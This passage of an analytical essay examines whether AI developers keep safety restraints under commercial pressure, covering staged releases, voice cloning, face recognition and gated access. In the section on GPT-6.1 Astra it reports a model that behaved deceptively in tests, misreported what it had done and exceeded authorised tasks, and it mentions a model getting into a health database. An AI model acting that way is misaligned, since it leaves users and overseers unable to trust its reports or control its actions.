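Those ten weeks are weak evidence that OpenAI could resist commercial pressure, because it faced hardly any. OpenAI gave GPT-2 away, so it lost no sales by waiting, and the complaints came from other researchers rather than customers. OpenAI never published the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and sold access to it instead.

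As far as anyone can tell, the delay also improved safety less than OpenAI had hoped. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) discusses Jack Clark's essay looking back on the decision, which he had worked on at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. Clark concluded that someone can be right about what is coming but wrong about its timing and severity, which is a problem if the forecast is the reason for acting now. According to Willison, by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. Leahy later co-founded the research collective EleutherAI, which argued that delaying the release of language models was no solution because well-funded organisations were building them anyway.

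### DALL·E 2 and staging by number of users

OpenAI also released DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in stages, but this time it offered the full model from the start and limited how many people could use it. It began with 200 testers in April 2022 and in May started admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. In July it said it would invite a million more and began to charge for heavier use. It ended the waiting list on 28 September, when about 1.5 million people were using the system.

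This version of the method has two advantages over the one OpenAI used for GPT-2. The developer can reverse each step because it keeps the weights, and it can see what people try to do with the system instead of guessing from forum posts. In May, for example, OpenAI reported that its checks had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images users downloaded or shared publicly. During the summer it used what it learned to tighten its filters. Shortly before it ended the waiting list, it let users edit photographs of real people's faces, which it had previously forbidden.

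Stability AI, a rival, tried a similar approach with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. It first offered the model as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened. Stability AI officially published them on 22 August 2022. Another competitor, Midjourney, had opened its image generator to the public in July.

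OpenAI ended its waiting list five weeks after anyone with a good graphics card could run a comparable model at home. The timing suggests that competition hastened this last step, but probably not the whole expansion. OpenAI had announced the million invitations a month before Stable Diffusion's official release, and it had its own reason to want more users once it was charging for images. Unlike GPT-2's delay, the waiting list did not end according to a plan, because OpenAI had not said in April what evidence would justify opening the service to everyone. In effect, OpenAI replaced a broad limit with a narrower one, since it still refused requests for sexual and violent images and for pictures of politicians.

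### GPT-4, Claude and LaMDA

In three other cases, developers held back a whole model that they could have released sooner. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Anthropic had trained the first version of its assistant, Claude, that spring, and Google had demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021. The developers opened all three to the public, at least through a waiting list, between 14 and 21 March 2023. In the meantime, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million users two months later.

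GPT-4 was the only one of the three that a rival's launch did not bring out. ChatGPT was OpenAI's own product and ran on an older model, and no competitor had anything better on the market. OpenAI spent the seven months between training and release on testing, with more than 50 outside experts who tried to make the model do harmful things, and on training it to refuse dangerous requests. (Later models would get much less time.)

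Two facts make the delay less impressive. First, some of the public already had access to GPT-4. On the day of the official release, Microsoft confirmed that its Bing chatbot had been running on an early version, so the chatbot that berated and threatened users in February 2023 was using the model that OpenAI was still preparing for launch. Second, OpenAI released GPT-4 even though expert forecasters it had consulted predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the danger of speeding up competition between AI developers. OpenAI reported this forecast in the document on GPT-4's risks that it published with the model.

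OpenAI had announced neither the model nor a condition for releasing it, so outsiders could not check whether the delay ended as planned. Customers would have wanted the model, but OpenAI gave up little by waiting because it led the market at the time.

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that in 2022 it had chosen to use Claude for safety research and not deploy it publicly, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. Anthropic had a working chatbot but let a competitor introduce the public to the idea, which was probably expensive.

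By Anthropic's own account, it ended the delay because the restraint no longer did any good after others' releases. Holding Claude back could not prevent a race that ChatGPT had already started. According to the loosening argument, a developer would also end such a delay, but because it was losing customers. Outsiders cannot tell how much the missed business also mattered to Anthropic, and both motives favored release. Any restraint meant to avoid pushing the field forward loses its purpose as soon as a less cautious developer catches up.

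Google's case is the clearest example of a rival ending a delay. Its researchers described a capable chatbot, Meena, in January 2020, and LaMDA was its successor. Two of the main engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed the company to let the public try their work. Executives refused, according to a Wall Street Journal article of March 2023, and in 2021 both men left to found a chatbot company, Character.AI. In August 2022 Google let small groups of people try LaMDA in an app with three narrow demonstrations, including one limited to conversations about dogs.

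In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google's leaders were still defending this caution. CNBC reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, had told employees that a wrong answer would damage Google's reputation far more than a startup's. On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. Google opened a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March and dropped it in May, when it offered Bard in more than 180 countries.

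Google's decision to hold back LaMDA passes the first four of the five tests for a restraint under commercial pressure. Google had demonstrated the capability, ChatGPT's popularity showed there was demand, OpenAI began selling a paid version in February 2023, and no law forbade a release. The decision fails the fifth test because Google abandoned it within months of ChatGPT's launch. The outcome is best described as "dropped", because Google had named no standard that LaMDA had to meet before release, and the main change that winter was the competition.

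Even so, Google had reason to fear for its reputation. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and when Reuters pointed this out, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Sotala's prediction that startups would exploit the caution of established firms fits these events rather well. Google remained cautious for almost two years while nobody else offered a popular chatbot, but abandoned that caution when a smaller company offered one.

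Google may also have held LaMDA back for those two years to protect its revenue. It earns most of its money from advertisements next to search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly might reduce the number of searches. If that was a major reason, the length of the delay is weak evidence of self-restraint.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2026 OpenAI again held back a whole model, this time facing much stronger competition. On 28 September it announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and build into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without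 checking with them first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

The danger with Astra was in how the model itself behaved, whereas in 2019 OpenAI had worried about what people would do with GPT-2. This makes it harder to separate restraint from ordinary quality control. OpenAI designed Astra to handle complex work with little human help. Businesses have good reason not to want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports the results, so some of the sales OpenAI gave up would have led to complaints.

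On the other hand, the faults were a matter of degree, and a company under pressure could have shipped the model with a warning. OpenAI gave up a planned launch shortly before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. Holding the model back was probably easier that September than it would have been a year earlier, however, because governments and the press were examining the behaviour of OpenAI's models after several incidents, including one in which an experimental model had got into an Australian health database. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also joined Dario Amodei of Anthropic in calling for slower development.

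Rai mentions no new release date and no measurable standard the model would have to meet. In early October 2026 the decision was little more than a week old, far too recent to count as a restraint that had held up against competition. If OpenAI retrains the model and releases it after publishing better results on the same tests, the delay will have served its purpose. The case would look much more like LaMDA if OpenAI released the model soon after a competitor's launch without publishing evidence that the deception had become rarer.

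## Capabilities built but not offered: voice cloning and face identification

A developer can also release a model but withhold one of its capabilities. Such a restraint can last for years while the rest of the product sells, so it often meets more competition than delaying a whole model does. Two examples are copying a person's voice and identifying a person in a photograph. Both capabilities work, other companies sell them, and people can use them on someone who never agreed to it.

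### Voice Engine

Voice Engine, a text-to-speech model that OpenAI first developed in late 2022, reads text aloud in a real person's voice after processing 15 seconds of that person's speech. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes the method. The model learned how different speakers pronounce a text by training on recordings paired with transcripts. To copy a new speaker, it takes the sample and its transcript, starts from random noise, and removes the noise step by step until the sound closely matches how that speaker would say the new words. OpenAI does not have to retrain the model for each voice, so copying one more person takes almost no extra work.

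OpenAI used Voice Engine in its products long before it let customers clone voices. It hired professional voice actors, recorded 15-second samples of them, and offered the resulting six preset voices through its programming interface (API). The same process produces preset voices and clones, so the restraint was a limit on who could supply the sample.

| Date | What OpenAI offered |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Nothing yet; staff tested a prototype |
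| September 2023 | Spoken conversation in ChatGPT, in voices based on hired actors |
| November 2023 | Six preset voices for developers |
| Late 2023 | Cloning for a small group of partners |
| March 2024 | A public preview of cloning, with no way to sign up |
| December 2025 | "Custom Voices" for eligible customers |
| September 2026 | Custom voices in its new conversational model, GPT-Live-1 |
| October 2026 | Voices invented from a written description, for every API customer |

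BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025) relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI had planned to add voice cloning to its API on 7 March 2024 under the name Custom Voices. OpenAI had already set prices and planned to start with 100 developers, chosen because their apps had a social benefit or used the technology responsibly. Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI had also applied to trademark the name Voice Engine. A company that has set prices and picked a launch date usually has a working product, so unfinished engineering probably doesn't explain the delay.

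OpenAI published a preview on 29 March instead of launching the model. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) said that the company would not release the technology widely for the time being, because imitating voices carried serious risks, especially in an election year. Thousands of voters in New Hampshire had recently received automated calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. Partners with access needed the original speaker's explicit consent and had to tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI put a hidden watermark in the audio and monitored how partners used the model.

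In the preview, OpenAI also said that any broad release of such technology should include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice to the service and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. It left open whether it would ever release Voice Engine, even with both safeguards in place.

### Custom Voices and the present rules

More than a year later, in May 2025, BGR found that cloning was still available only to a short list of partners. On 22 December 2025, OpenAI announced "broader access to Custom Voices" in *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025). The word "broader" implies that some customers already had access.

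Custom Voices offers the same capability as Voice Engine, since the customer supplies a short recording and gets back a voice that imitates it. OpenAI also used the name it had reportedly chosen for the cancelled launch of March 2024. The underlying model is probably different, because Salama never mentions Voice Engine and the feature runs on newer models that OpenAI released in 2025. It still makes sense to treat the two as one withheld capability, because the choice of model makes no difference to a person whose voice is copied.

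By late October 2026, access was wider than in 2024 but still not public. OpenAI limited cloning from a recording to eligible customers, who had to go through its sales team, and allowed each organisation 20 such voices. The speaker had to record a set sentence of consent in one of 16 languages. The customer then uploaded a sample of up to 60 seconds, which the system rejected if the voice did not match the consent recording. This voice check is clearly the first safeguard from the 2024 preview. The customer documentation did not mention a list of blocked voices, though OpenAI may have kept one.

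Someone could get past the consent check by having a less careful company's cloning service read the sentence, which OpenAI publishes, in the victim's voice. But anyone who can do that already has a clone and gains little from a second one. The check works better against people who have only found a recording of their victim online, and they are probably the larger group.

Ordinary ChatGPT users still could not clone a voice in conversation when OpenAI introduced GPT-Live there in July 2026. The model spoke in preset voices and had protection against imitating a real person, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI запустила GPT-Live*. On 16 October 2026, OpenAI opened a separate voice tool to all API customers. It generates a voice from a text description such as "calm" or "lively", without a recording, according to menow.fr's *OpenAI permet de créer une voix d’IA à partir d’une simple description*.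 OpenAI tells customers not to ask it to imitate a named person, though a patient user could presumably describe someone's accent, pitch and rasp without giving the name.

OpenAI partly relaxed its restraint on voice cloning in September 2025, three months before the Custom Voices announcement, when it launched the video app Sora. Users could record a short clip of themselves, and the app would put them into generated videos with their own face and voice. They did not need a contract with OpenAI's sales team. Sora checked that the person in the recording was the account holder and confined the copied voice to its own videos, so users could not easily clone a stranger's voice or use a copied voice in phone calls.

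### Did OpenAI resist its rivals?

OpenAI had plenty of competition in voice cloning. Fortune reported in March 2024 that a number of start-ups already sold it, and the best known of them, ElevenLabs, had reached a valuation of $1.1 billion that January, according to Entrepreneur. It had opened its service to the public only a year earlier. Microsoft offered a "personal voice" service, for which it requires the speaker to read aloud a consent statement that includes their name and the name of the company that will use the voice.

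Other frontier developers later offered voice cloning too. *LatestLY's xAI Voice Cloning API Launched (2026)* reproduces an announcement of 1 May 2026 in which xAI opened cloning to developers. The Decoder's *xAI's new Custom Voices feature turns a minute of speech* describes a check much like OpenAI's, except that users read a passphrase, which the system verifies in real time. xAI makes the strong claim that cloning somebody else's voice is therefore impossible. By September 2026, Google's *Voice replication* page gave instructions for copying a speaker's voice through the Gemini API.

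OpenAI's restraint on Voice Engine therefore meets all five tests for a restraint kept under commercial pressure. The model worked, customers wanted it, rivals sold voice cloning, and no general US law forbade selling it. The restraint also lasted almost three years after ElevenLabs opened its service. In that time OpenAI released newer speech models and limited them to preset voices too. One of them, gpt-4o-mini-tts, let developers change a preset voice's accent, pitch and tone by typing instructions, according to VentureBeat. This gave developers some of what they might have wanted from a clone.

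The outcome is best labelled "replaced by a narrower restraint". OpenAI widened access from a few partners to eligible customers, but it added a consent check that addresses the original danger fairly directly. The timing doesn't suggest that OpenAI was rushing to match competitors, since it widened access in December 2025, more than four months before xAI's launch and long after the start-ups had established themselves.

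The restraint's cost to OpenAI is less clear. OpenAI was already selling speech in preset voices, so it lost only the customers who needed a particular person's voice. The largest of those may have got access anyway, since the early partners included HeyGen, which translates videos while keeping the speaker's voice. OpenAI also had reason to avoid a scandal over a cloned celebrity, especially after May 2024, when the actress Scarlett Johansson complained publicly that one of ChatGPT's preset voices sounded like her. OpenAI withdrew the voice but denied that it had meant to imitate her.

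The public probably gained less from the restraint than its length suggests. The fake Biden calls and the voice scams that worried BGR both happened without OpenAI's help. BGR argues that OpenAI's planned price, $15 for a million units of text, was so low that a release would have made such fraud even cheaper. That is plausible for large-scale fraud, but the price hardly matters to a criminal who needs only one convincing phone call.

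### Voice models that stayed in the laboratory

Meta and Microsoft each described a voice model and declined to release it. In June 2023 Meta presented Voicebox, which it said could match a speaker's style from a sample as short as two seconds. Meta often published the weights of its language models in those years, but it withheld Voicebox's weights and code because of the risk of misuse, and published a paper and audio samples instead. A year later Microsoft described VALL-E 2, which it said had reached human parity on two standard sets of test recordings. Microsoft called the model purely a research project and said it had no plans to put it into a product or open it to the public.

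When Microsoft withheld VALL-E 2, it was already selling synthetic copies of consenting speakers' voices through its personal voice service. Refusing access to the model even to selected customers, as OpenAI had not done, therefore did not show stronger restraint than OpenAI's. Meta also kept Voicebox from all customers, but it had no voice cloning service to sell and so gave up little revenue. Neither case is good evidence of how developers act under commercial pressure.

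The speaking version of GPT-4o can imitate voices as a side effect of taking in and producing sound directly, without first turning speech into text. In its August 2024 report on the model's risks, OpenAI described rare cases during testing in which the model suddenly continued in a voice like the user's own without being asked. OpenAI had already announced in June that it would restrict the model to preset voices. It enforced this with a second program that checks the output and stops the conversation if the voice deviates from the chosen preset. Because the capability comes with the model, OpenAI has to keep suppressing it in every conversation for as long as it sells the model.

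### Google's refusal to sell face recognition

Three tasks that software can perform on faces are easy to confuse. Detection locates any faces in a picture. Verification checks whether two pictures show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks. Identification compares one face with a collection of known faces to find a name. To do this, a program turns each face into a list of numbers, so that pictures of the same person give similar lists, and looks for the closest match.

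Identification is the most dangerous of these uses because it lets a stranger find out who someone is. It also produces more false matches as the collection of faces grows. If a program wrongly matches two people once in a million comparisons, a search through ten million faces will return ten false matches on average. A police force that treats the first of them as a suspect may arrest the wrong person.

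Google could identify faces well by the middle of the 2010s. Its researchers published a very accurate face-matching system in 2015, and its photo service began grouping users' pictures by the people in them that year. But in December 2018 Kent Walker, a senior executive, wrote that Google Cloud, which rents computing power and software to other businesses, would not sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through important questions of technology and policy.

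That limit was still in place more than seven years later. According to a March 2026 copy of its documentation, Google Cloud's image-analysis service does not support recognising specific individuals. It does draw a box around each face, mark the position of the eyes, nose, mouth and other features, and estimate whether the person looks joyful, sad, angry or surprised and whether they are wearing something on their head.

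Google made one narrow exception, a service that let approved media companies recognise a limited set of celebrities, for example to search a broadcaster's archive for an actor. According to the loosening argument, such an exception should grow to cover more famous people and then everyone. Google closed the service in September 2025, possibly because few customers used it. In that case the closure would be little evidence of caution, but the exception still did not become a way round the rule.

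Amazon had been selling face identification since 2016, including to American police, so Google's customers could buy it elsewhere. Amazon stopped police use of its service in June 2020, at first for a year and then indefinitely, but continued to sell it to other customers. Microsoft also sold face identification, and from 2022 required customers to apply for access. Clearview AI built a search engine from billions of photographs taken from the internet and sold it to police forces. No US federal law prevented Google from competing with them, although some states restricted the collection of face data.

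Google's refusal therefore passes all five tests and counts as "kept". Among withheld capabilities, it is the best counterexample to the claim that operators always loosen their restraints. Google maintained it through several generations of technology and while rivals offered the same product, even though it had an obvious way to sell the capability.

The case is a little weaker because face recognition would probably have added only a small amount to what Google Cloud earns from renting out computers. Selling it to governments could also have led engineers to leave, since employees had just revolted over a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. And Google withheld only its own face-recognition software, so a customer can still rent a Google server and run someone else's on it.

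Even so, the premise that nothing offsets the gain from loosening a restraint looks wrong in this case. Google could have sold the capability at any time since 2018, and its reasons for not doing so, whatever they were, outweighed the gain.

### What OpenAI's refusal cost blind users

General-purpose AI models raised the problem again, because a model trained on millions of captioned photographs learns to recognize some of the faces in them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 with vision (GPT-4V) in 2022 and began giving outside users early access in March 2023. It published a report on the model's risks, the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), that September, as it was opening the feature to the public.

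To test whether the model would name people, OpenAI showed it photographs of celebrities and members of Congress from public collections, and photographs of employees to represent private individuals. It measured how often the model refused and how often it chose the right name from five options. After OpenAI trained the model to decline, it refused more than 98% of the time and its accuracy fell to 0%. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time, so the 0% score reflects the refusals rather than an inability to recognize faces.

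The report does not give the model's accuracy before this training, so it does not show how much capability OpenAI was holding back. According to a New York Times article of July 2023, the model could identify mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page, and was much less thorough than a dedicated face search engine.

Blind people were the group that most wanted face analysis. Be My Eyes, whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers, had built GPT-4V into a tool that describes phone photographs. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it from March to early August 2023, and by September, 16,000 users were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers repeatedly asked what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that sighted people get this information by standing in a public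 place or looking in a mirror.

OpenAI responded by working on safeguards that would let the app describe faces without naming anyone. It also hoped to find a way for blind people to identify others "just like sighted people do" while protecting privacy. The safeguards would address much of the complaint, since describing an expression or a hairstyle doesn't require a name, but they would not help someone who wants to know which colleague has just walked in.

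Demand from blind users is an awkward case for the loosening argument. The demand was strong and easy to sympathise with, but it came from a small group of customers who had no better option among the leading chatbots. Anthropic, for example, also tells developers in its instructions for Claude that the model will refuse to name people from their faces. OpenAI therefore probably lost few customers by refusing. Specialised services such as PimEyes sold face search to the public, but they did not compete with ChatGPT for its other uses.

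OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from building facial-recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and from identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement. These rules cover customers' use of the technology and are narrower than the refusals of 2023, which applied to any photograph of a person. OpenAI could let the model name a film star in a photograph without lifting the ban on databases, so the policies alone don't show whether the original restraint is still fully in place.

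### Face recognition returns at Meta

Meta offered face recognition to Facebook users for years, using it to suggest whom to tag in photographs. In November 2021 it announced that it would shut the system down and delete the face data of more than a billion people. The feature was popular, and more than a third of Facebook's daily users had turned it on, but no rival social network was drawing users away with a better version.

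Meta brought face recognition back in October 2024 for two purposes. It began comparing faces in suspicious advertisements with celebrities' profile pictures, because scammers often use pictures of celebrities to advertise fake investments. It also began testing video selfies to let people prove that a locked account was theirs. Meta said it would delete the face data after each comparison. In 2025 it extended the system to Britain and the European Union.

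Both uses protect the person whose face the software examines, without telling one user who another is. By the end of 2025, Meta had replaced its complete withdrawal with a narrower restraint that still covered the main danger. Costly lawsuits over the old system had given it a strong reason to be careful.

In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was working on a smart-glasses feature that would go much further. Known internally as "Name Tag", it would let the wearer identify people and learn about them through Meta's AI assistant. An internal document from 2025 reportedly recommended launching it while the campaign groups likely to object were busy with other matters. If the report is accurate, at least some people at Meta thought public criticism was keeping the restraint in place, and were looking for a time when it would be weaker. The document fits very well with Sotala's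 prediction that operators keep feeling the pressure even while a limit holds.

### Images of public figures

OpenAI loosened a related restraint while still holding back voice cloning. Its image generator DALL·E 2 had refused to depict politicians, and DALL·E 3 declined requests that named a public figure. In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator based on GPT-4o to ChatGPT and dropped the general refusal to depict public figures. Adults the model can depict may instead ask OpenAI to add them to an opt-out list.

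Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the decision that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). She wrote that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. On public figures, she argued that the company should not decide who is important enough to deserve protection, and that the opt-out list lets each person decide. She also thought that staff at AI companies easily imagine the worst use of a feature but tend to overlook its small everyday benefits and the good uses that a ban prevents.

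Jang also relaxed the rules on hate symbols in educational or cultural settings and on edits to a person's appearance, but kept stricter rules for anything involving minors. She expected people to accuse OpenAI of lowering its standards, and said the change was based on research, debate and better technical ways to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Her argument about everyday benefits is good, and the old rule did block satire and harmless jokes along with deception. The argument for the opt-out list is weaker. A list protects only people who know about it and act on it, whereas the earlier refusal protected politicians who had never heard of DALL·E. Someone may not learn that they needed to be on the list until a fake picture has spread. OpenAI could have avoided having to decide who counts as a public figure by asking for consent from everyone.

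Her explanation does not mention competition. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had been producing realistic pictures of leading politicians with few limits since August 2024, seven months before OpenAI changed its rule. OpenAI did not copy xAI at once, and it kept its rule through the American presidential election. But users who wanted such pictures had an alternative, and ChatGPT's image generator was a mass-market product whose refusals often irritated users. Both the stated reasons and the commercial ones favored the change, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each mattered.

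The old rule is better described as dropped than as replaced by a narrower restraint. OpenAI still refused some harmful images of real people, but the rule was meant to prevent convincing fakes of public figures in general, and the opt-out list leaves most public figures exposed. OpenAI had set no condition in advance for lifting the rule, and Jang gives no test results showing that the more precise methods caught deceptive images as reliably as the refusal had. By May, BGR was citing deepfakes made with the new generator as a reason to keep Voice Engine closed.

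OpenAI applied a stricter rule to video with sound than to still images, although both rules came after the new approach of March 2025. When it launched Sora as an app that September, it blocked videos of living public figures unless they had agreed to appear, reversing the opt-out principle. It did allow videos of historical figures, but within weeks it had to stop users from generating videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful ones.

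## Access by permission: closed weights, approved users and forbidden uses

Under gated access, a developer sells a capability only through its own service and on its own conditions, so it can monitor what customers do with it, limit their use and cut them off. Google, by contrast, withheld face recognition by refusing to sell it.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the arrangement and made the case for it. Structured access is a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. It is meant to prevent harmful uses and to stop users from escaping the limits by altering the system or building a copy. The limits can be part of the software or the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical texts from the training data, or it could vet its customers and turn away anyone who plans to offer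 diagnoses.

Shevlane's argument for selling access to a model instead of publishing its files starts from the fact that the weights are both information and a tool. A developer can't publish just enough of the information to permit only the good uses. Researchers at Microsoft tried something like this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by publishing the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. People without that code couldn't use the model at all, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for any purpose. A developer also can't take back a published file or stop its recipients from passing it on. By this standard, the staged release of GPT-2 was not structured access, because OpenAI only chose which files to publish and when.

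Shevlane argued in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that withholding a model altogether also prevents outsiders from studying its faults. By contrast, researchers could test the truthfulness and biases of OpenAI's GPT-3 through its online service without owning a copy.

The obvious objection to structured access is that it gives a great deal of power to companies with a commercial interest in how they use it. Shevlane replied that publishing the weights would not spread that power around, because each user could do as they liked with the model but would have no say over what others did with it. He suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access instead. That is a good answer to people who call open weights democratic, but until somebody else sets the rules, companies decide whether to admit the customers they profit from. They can also relax a condition for one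 customer at a time, without releasing anything that outsiders would notice.

Developers restrict access by withholding model weights, admitting only approved users, and forbidding certain uses or customers. Some of these limits burden the developer much more than others.

### Keeping the weights

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. The largest version had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the full GPT-2. OpenAI did not publish its weights. From 11 June it offered the model through an API, the company's first commercial product.

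OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this choice. Sales would help pay for its research. Few organisations other than big companies could have run such large models, so a service would reach smaller businesses that a download would not. A service would also let OpenAI respond to misuse, which it had found difficult to prevent with a published model like GPT-2. OpenAI thought it "inherently safer" to start with limited access and broaden it over time.

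OpenAI later had evidence for the safety argument. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect and cut off hackers backed by foreign states, who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. If the hackers had held the weights, they could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI noticing. After losing their accounts, they could presumably switch to a model with published weights, so the benefit of cutting them off was that they had to use a worse model.

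OpenAI also made money by keeping GPT-3's weights private, so its decision is weak evidence of whether it could resist commercial pressure. In September 2020, it announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and that the API had already drawn tens of thousands of applications for access (OpenAI, 2020). Microsoft and the applicants would have had little reason to pay for a model they could download. Google and Anthropic have also kept the weights of their strongest models private.

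### OpenAI publishes a model again

OpenAI came under pressure to publish weights in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released those of R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best on many reasoning tests. Sam Altman said shortly afterwards that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on publishing weights. On 31 March he announced that it would release an open model within months, which Fortune (2025) called a "pretty big about-face". It would be OpenAI's first open language model since GPT-2, though the company had in the meantime published CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, and Whisper, which transcribes speech.

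OpenAI postponed the release twice. In June Altman moved it to later in the summer. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he delayed it again without setting a new date so that staff could run more safety tests. He noted that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025.

Before the release, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious group could make the larger model. It trained a copy further on dangerous biology and on hacking problems, and concluded that even this version stayed below the "High" capability level in its safety rules. It also judged that the model added little to what people could already do with other open models. OpenAI had recommended such tests in its 2024 comment because malicious users could modify an open model to make it more capable of harm.

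The July delay had a stated purpose, and OpenAI ran relevant tests, so it comes close to a restraint that ended as planned. But Altman had not said in advance which results would have stopped the release. Several Chinese developers were publishing strong models that summer, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason not to wait much longer.

OpenAI still kept the broader restraint. Two days after publishing the open models, it launched its new flagship, GPT-5, without releasing the weights. Competition had led it to give away a good model but not its best, as one would expect of a company that earns its revenue from its best model.

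### From a waiting list to open sign-up

Approving users costs a developer more than withholding the weights, because it means turning away people who want to pay. When OpenAI launched the GPT-3 service, it admitted customers to a private trial and required every application built on the model to pass a review before going live. Reviewers asked how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it, and how the customer planned to handle misuse.

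OpenAI worried most about open-ended applications, which let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It wanted to keep customers from building a general chatbot, but it would probably have accepted Shevlane's example of one that answers only questions about mathematics. A customer could restrict the model this way by adding a few sample questions and answers before each user's question, including one in which the bot declines to discuss an election. OpenAI could see these prompts, so in theory it would notice if the customer later removed the restriction.

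OpenAI then relaxed the conditions in steps:

| Date | Condition for building on OpenAI's models |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | Admission to a private trial, and approval of each application before launch |
| November 2021 | No waiting list in supported countries; applications still need approval |
| October 2022 | Developers submit applications but need not wait for approval |
| November 2022 | No registration of applications; OpenAI looks for violations afterwards |
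| November 2026 | Approval required for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses, and for services that resell direct access |

OpenAI (2021) attributed the end of the waiting list to "progress with safeguards". It cited versions of GPT-3 that followed instructions better, a free filter that developers could use to catch harmful text, its monitoring for misuse, and its review of applications. It still forbade some content outright. For example, it banned adult material because its software could not yet reliably tell acceptable uses from harmful ones.

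These changes were real, and more specific than anything Microsoft offered when it raised the limit on Bing conversations. But OpenAI published no measurements with the announcement, and in 2020 it had set no standard for the safeguards to meet. It also had competition by then, because three months earlier, in August 2021, AI21 Labs had opened a language model of about the same size to anyone who signed up. OpenAI replaced the waiting list with a narrower restraint, as it still checked what customers built.

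A year later OpenAI stopped checking applications in advance. The change log in its *Usage policies* (2026) records that from 25 October 2022 developers no longer had to wait for approval, and that from 9 November they no longer had to register their applications. OpenAI wrote that it would watch for violations with automated and manual methods. It had already been monitoring customers while the reviews were in force, so it added nothing to replace them, and monitoring can stop a harmful application only after it has started operating.

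OpenAI launched ChatGPT three weeks after it stopped registering applications. ChatGPT was a general chatbot of the sort OpenAI had not wanted its customers to build. OpenAI had trained it to decline many harmful requests that the first GPT-3 would readily have fulfilled, so it was less dangerous than a similar product would have been in 2020. Advance approval still counts as a dropped restraint, because OpenAI had named no condition for ending it and put nothing comparable in its place.

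The staff time needed to read each application probably contributed, since tens of thousands of developers were using the service by November 2021. Gwern argued that a human overseer becomes the bottleneck as an AI system improves. Here the overseers were the vendor's own reviewers, and they slowed the growth in customers.

### Cyber capabilities for selected customers

In 2026 developers went back to limiting their models' most dangerous capabilities to approved users. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders fix them and attackers exploit them. The developer often cannot tell from a request which of the two it is helping, but it can find out more about who is asking.

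Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to organisations in Project Glasswing, which use it to find and fix flaws in important software. It later added about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. OpenAI, by contrast, began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. At launch, it planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak, with less restrictive safeguards.

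OpenAI's method costs it less, because ordinary customers can still buy everything else the model does. It also depends on refusals, which people will try to trick their way past. Anthropic avoids that problem with outsiders, who cannot send Mythos Preview a request at all, but it gives up all the other business the model could have brought in.

OpenAI had outlined the idea in its 2024 comment, which suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to powerful models so that they could improve their defences. It compared this to the way security researchers keep a newly found flaw secret until the software's owner has repaired it. By that reasoning, such limits are meant to be temporary, and admitting more defenders is part of the plan. But a model that keeps finding new flaws has no equivalent of the repair that ends the secrecy, so the developer has to decide for itself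 when the world is ready for wider access.

These limits had been in force for only a few months by November 2026, so they are little evidence of whether such limits last. They are slight evidence against the rivalry premise, because two of the leading developers adopted similar limits in the same year.

### Military use at OpenAI and Google

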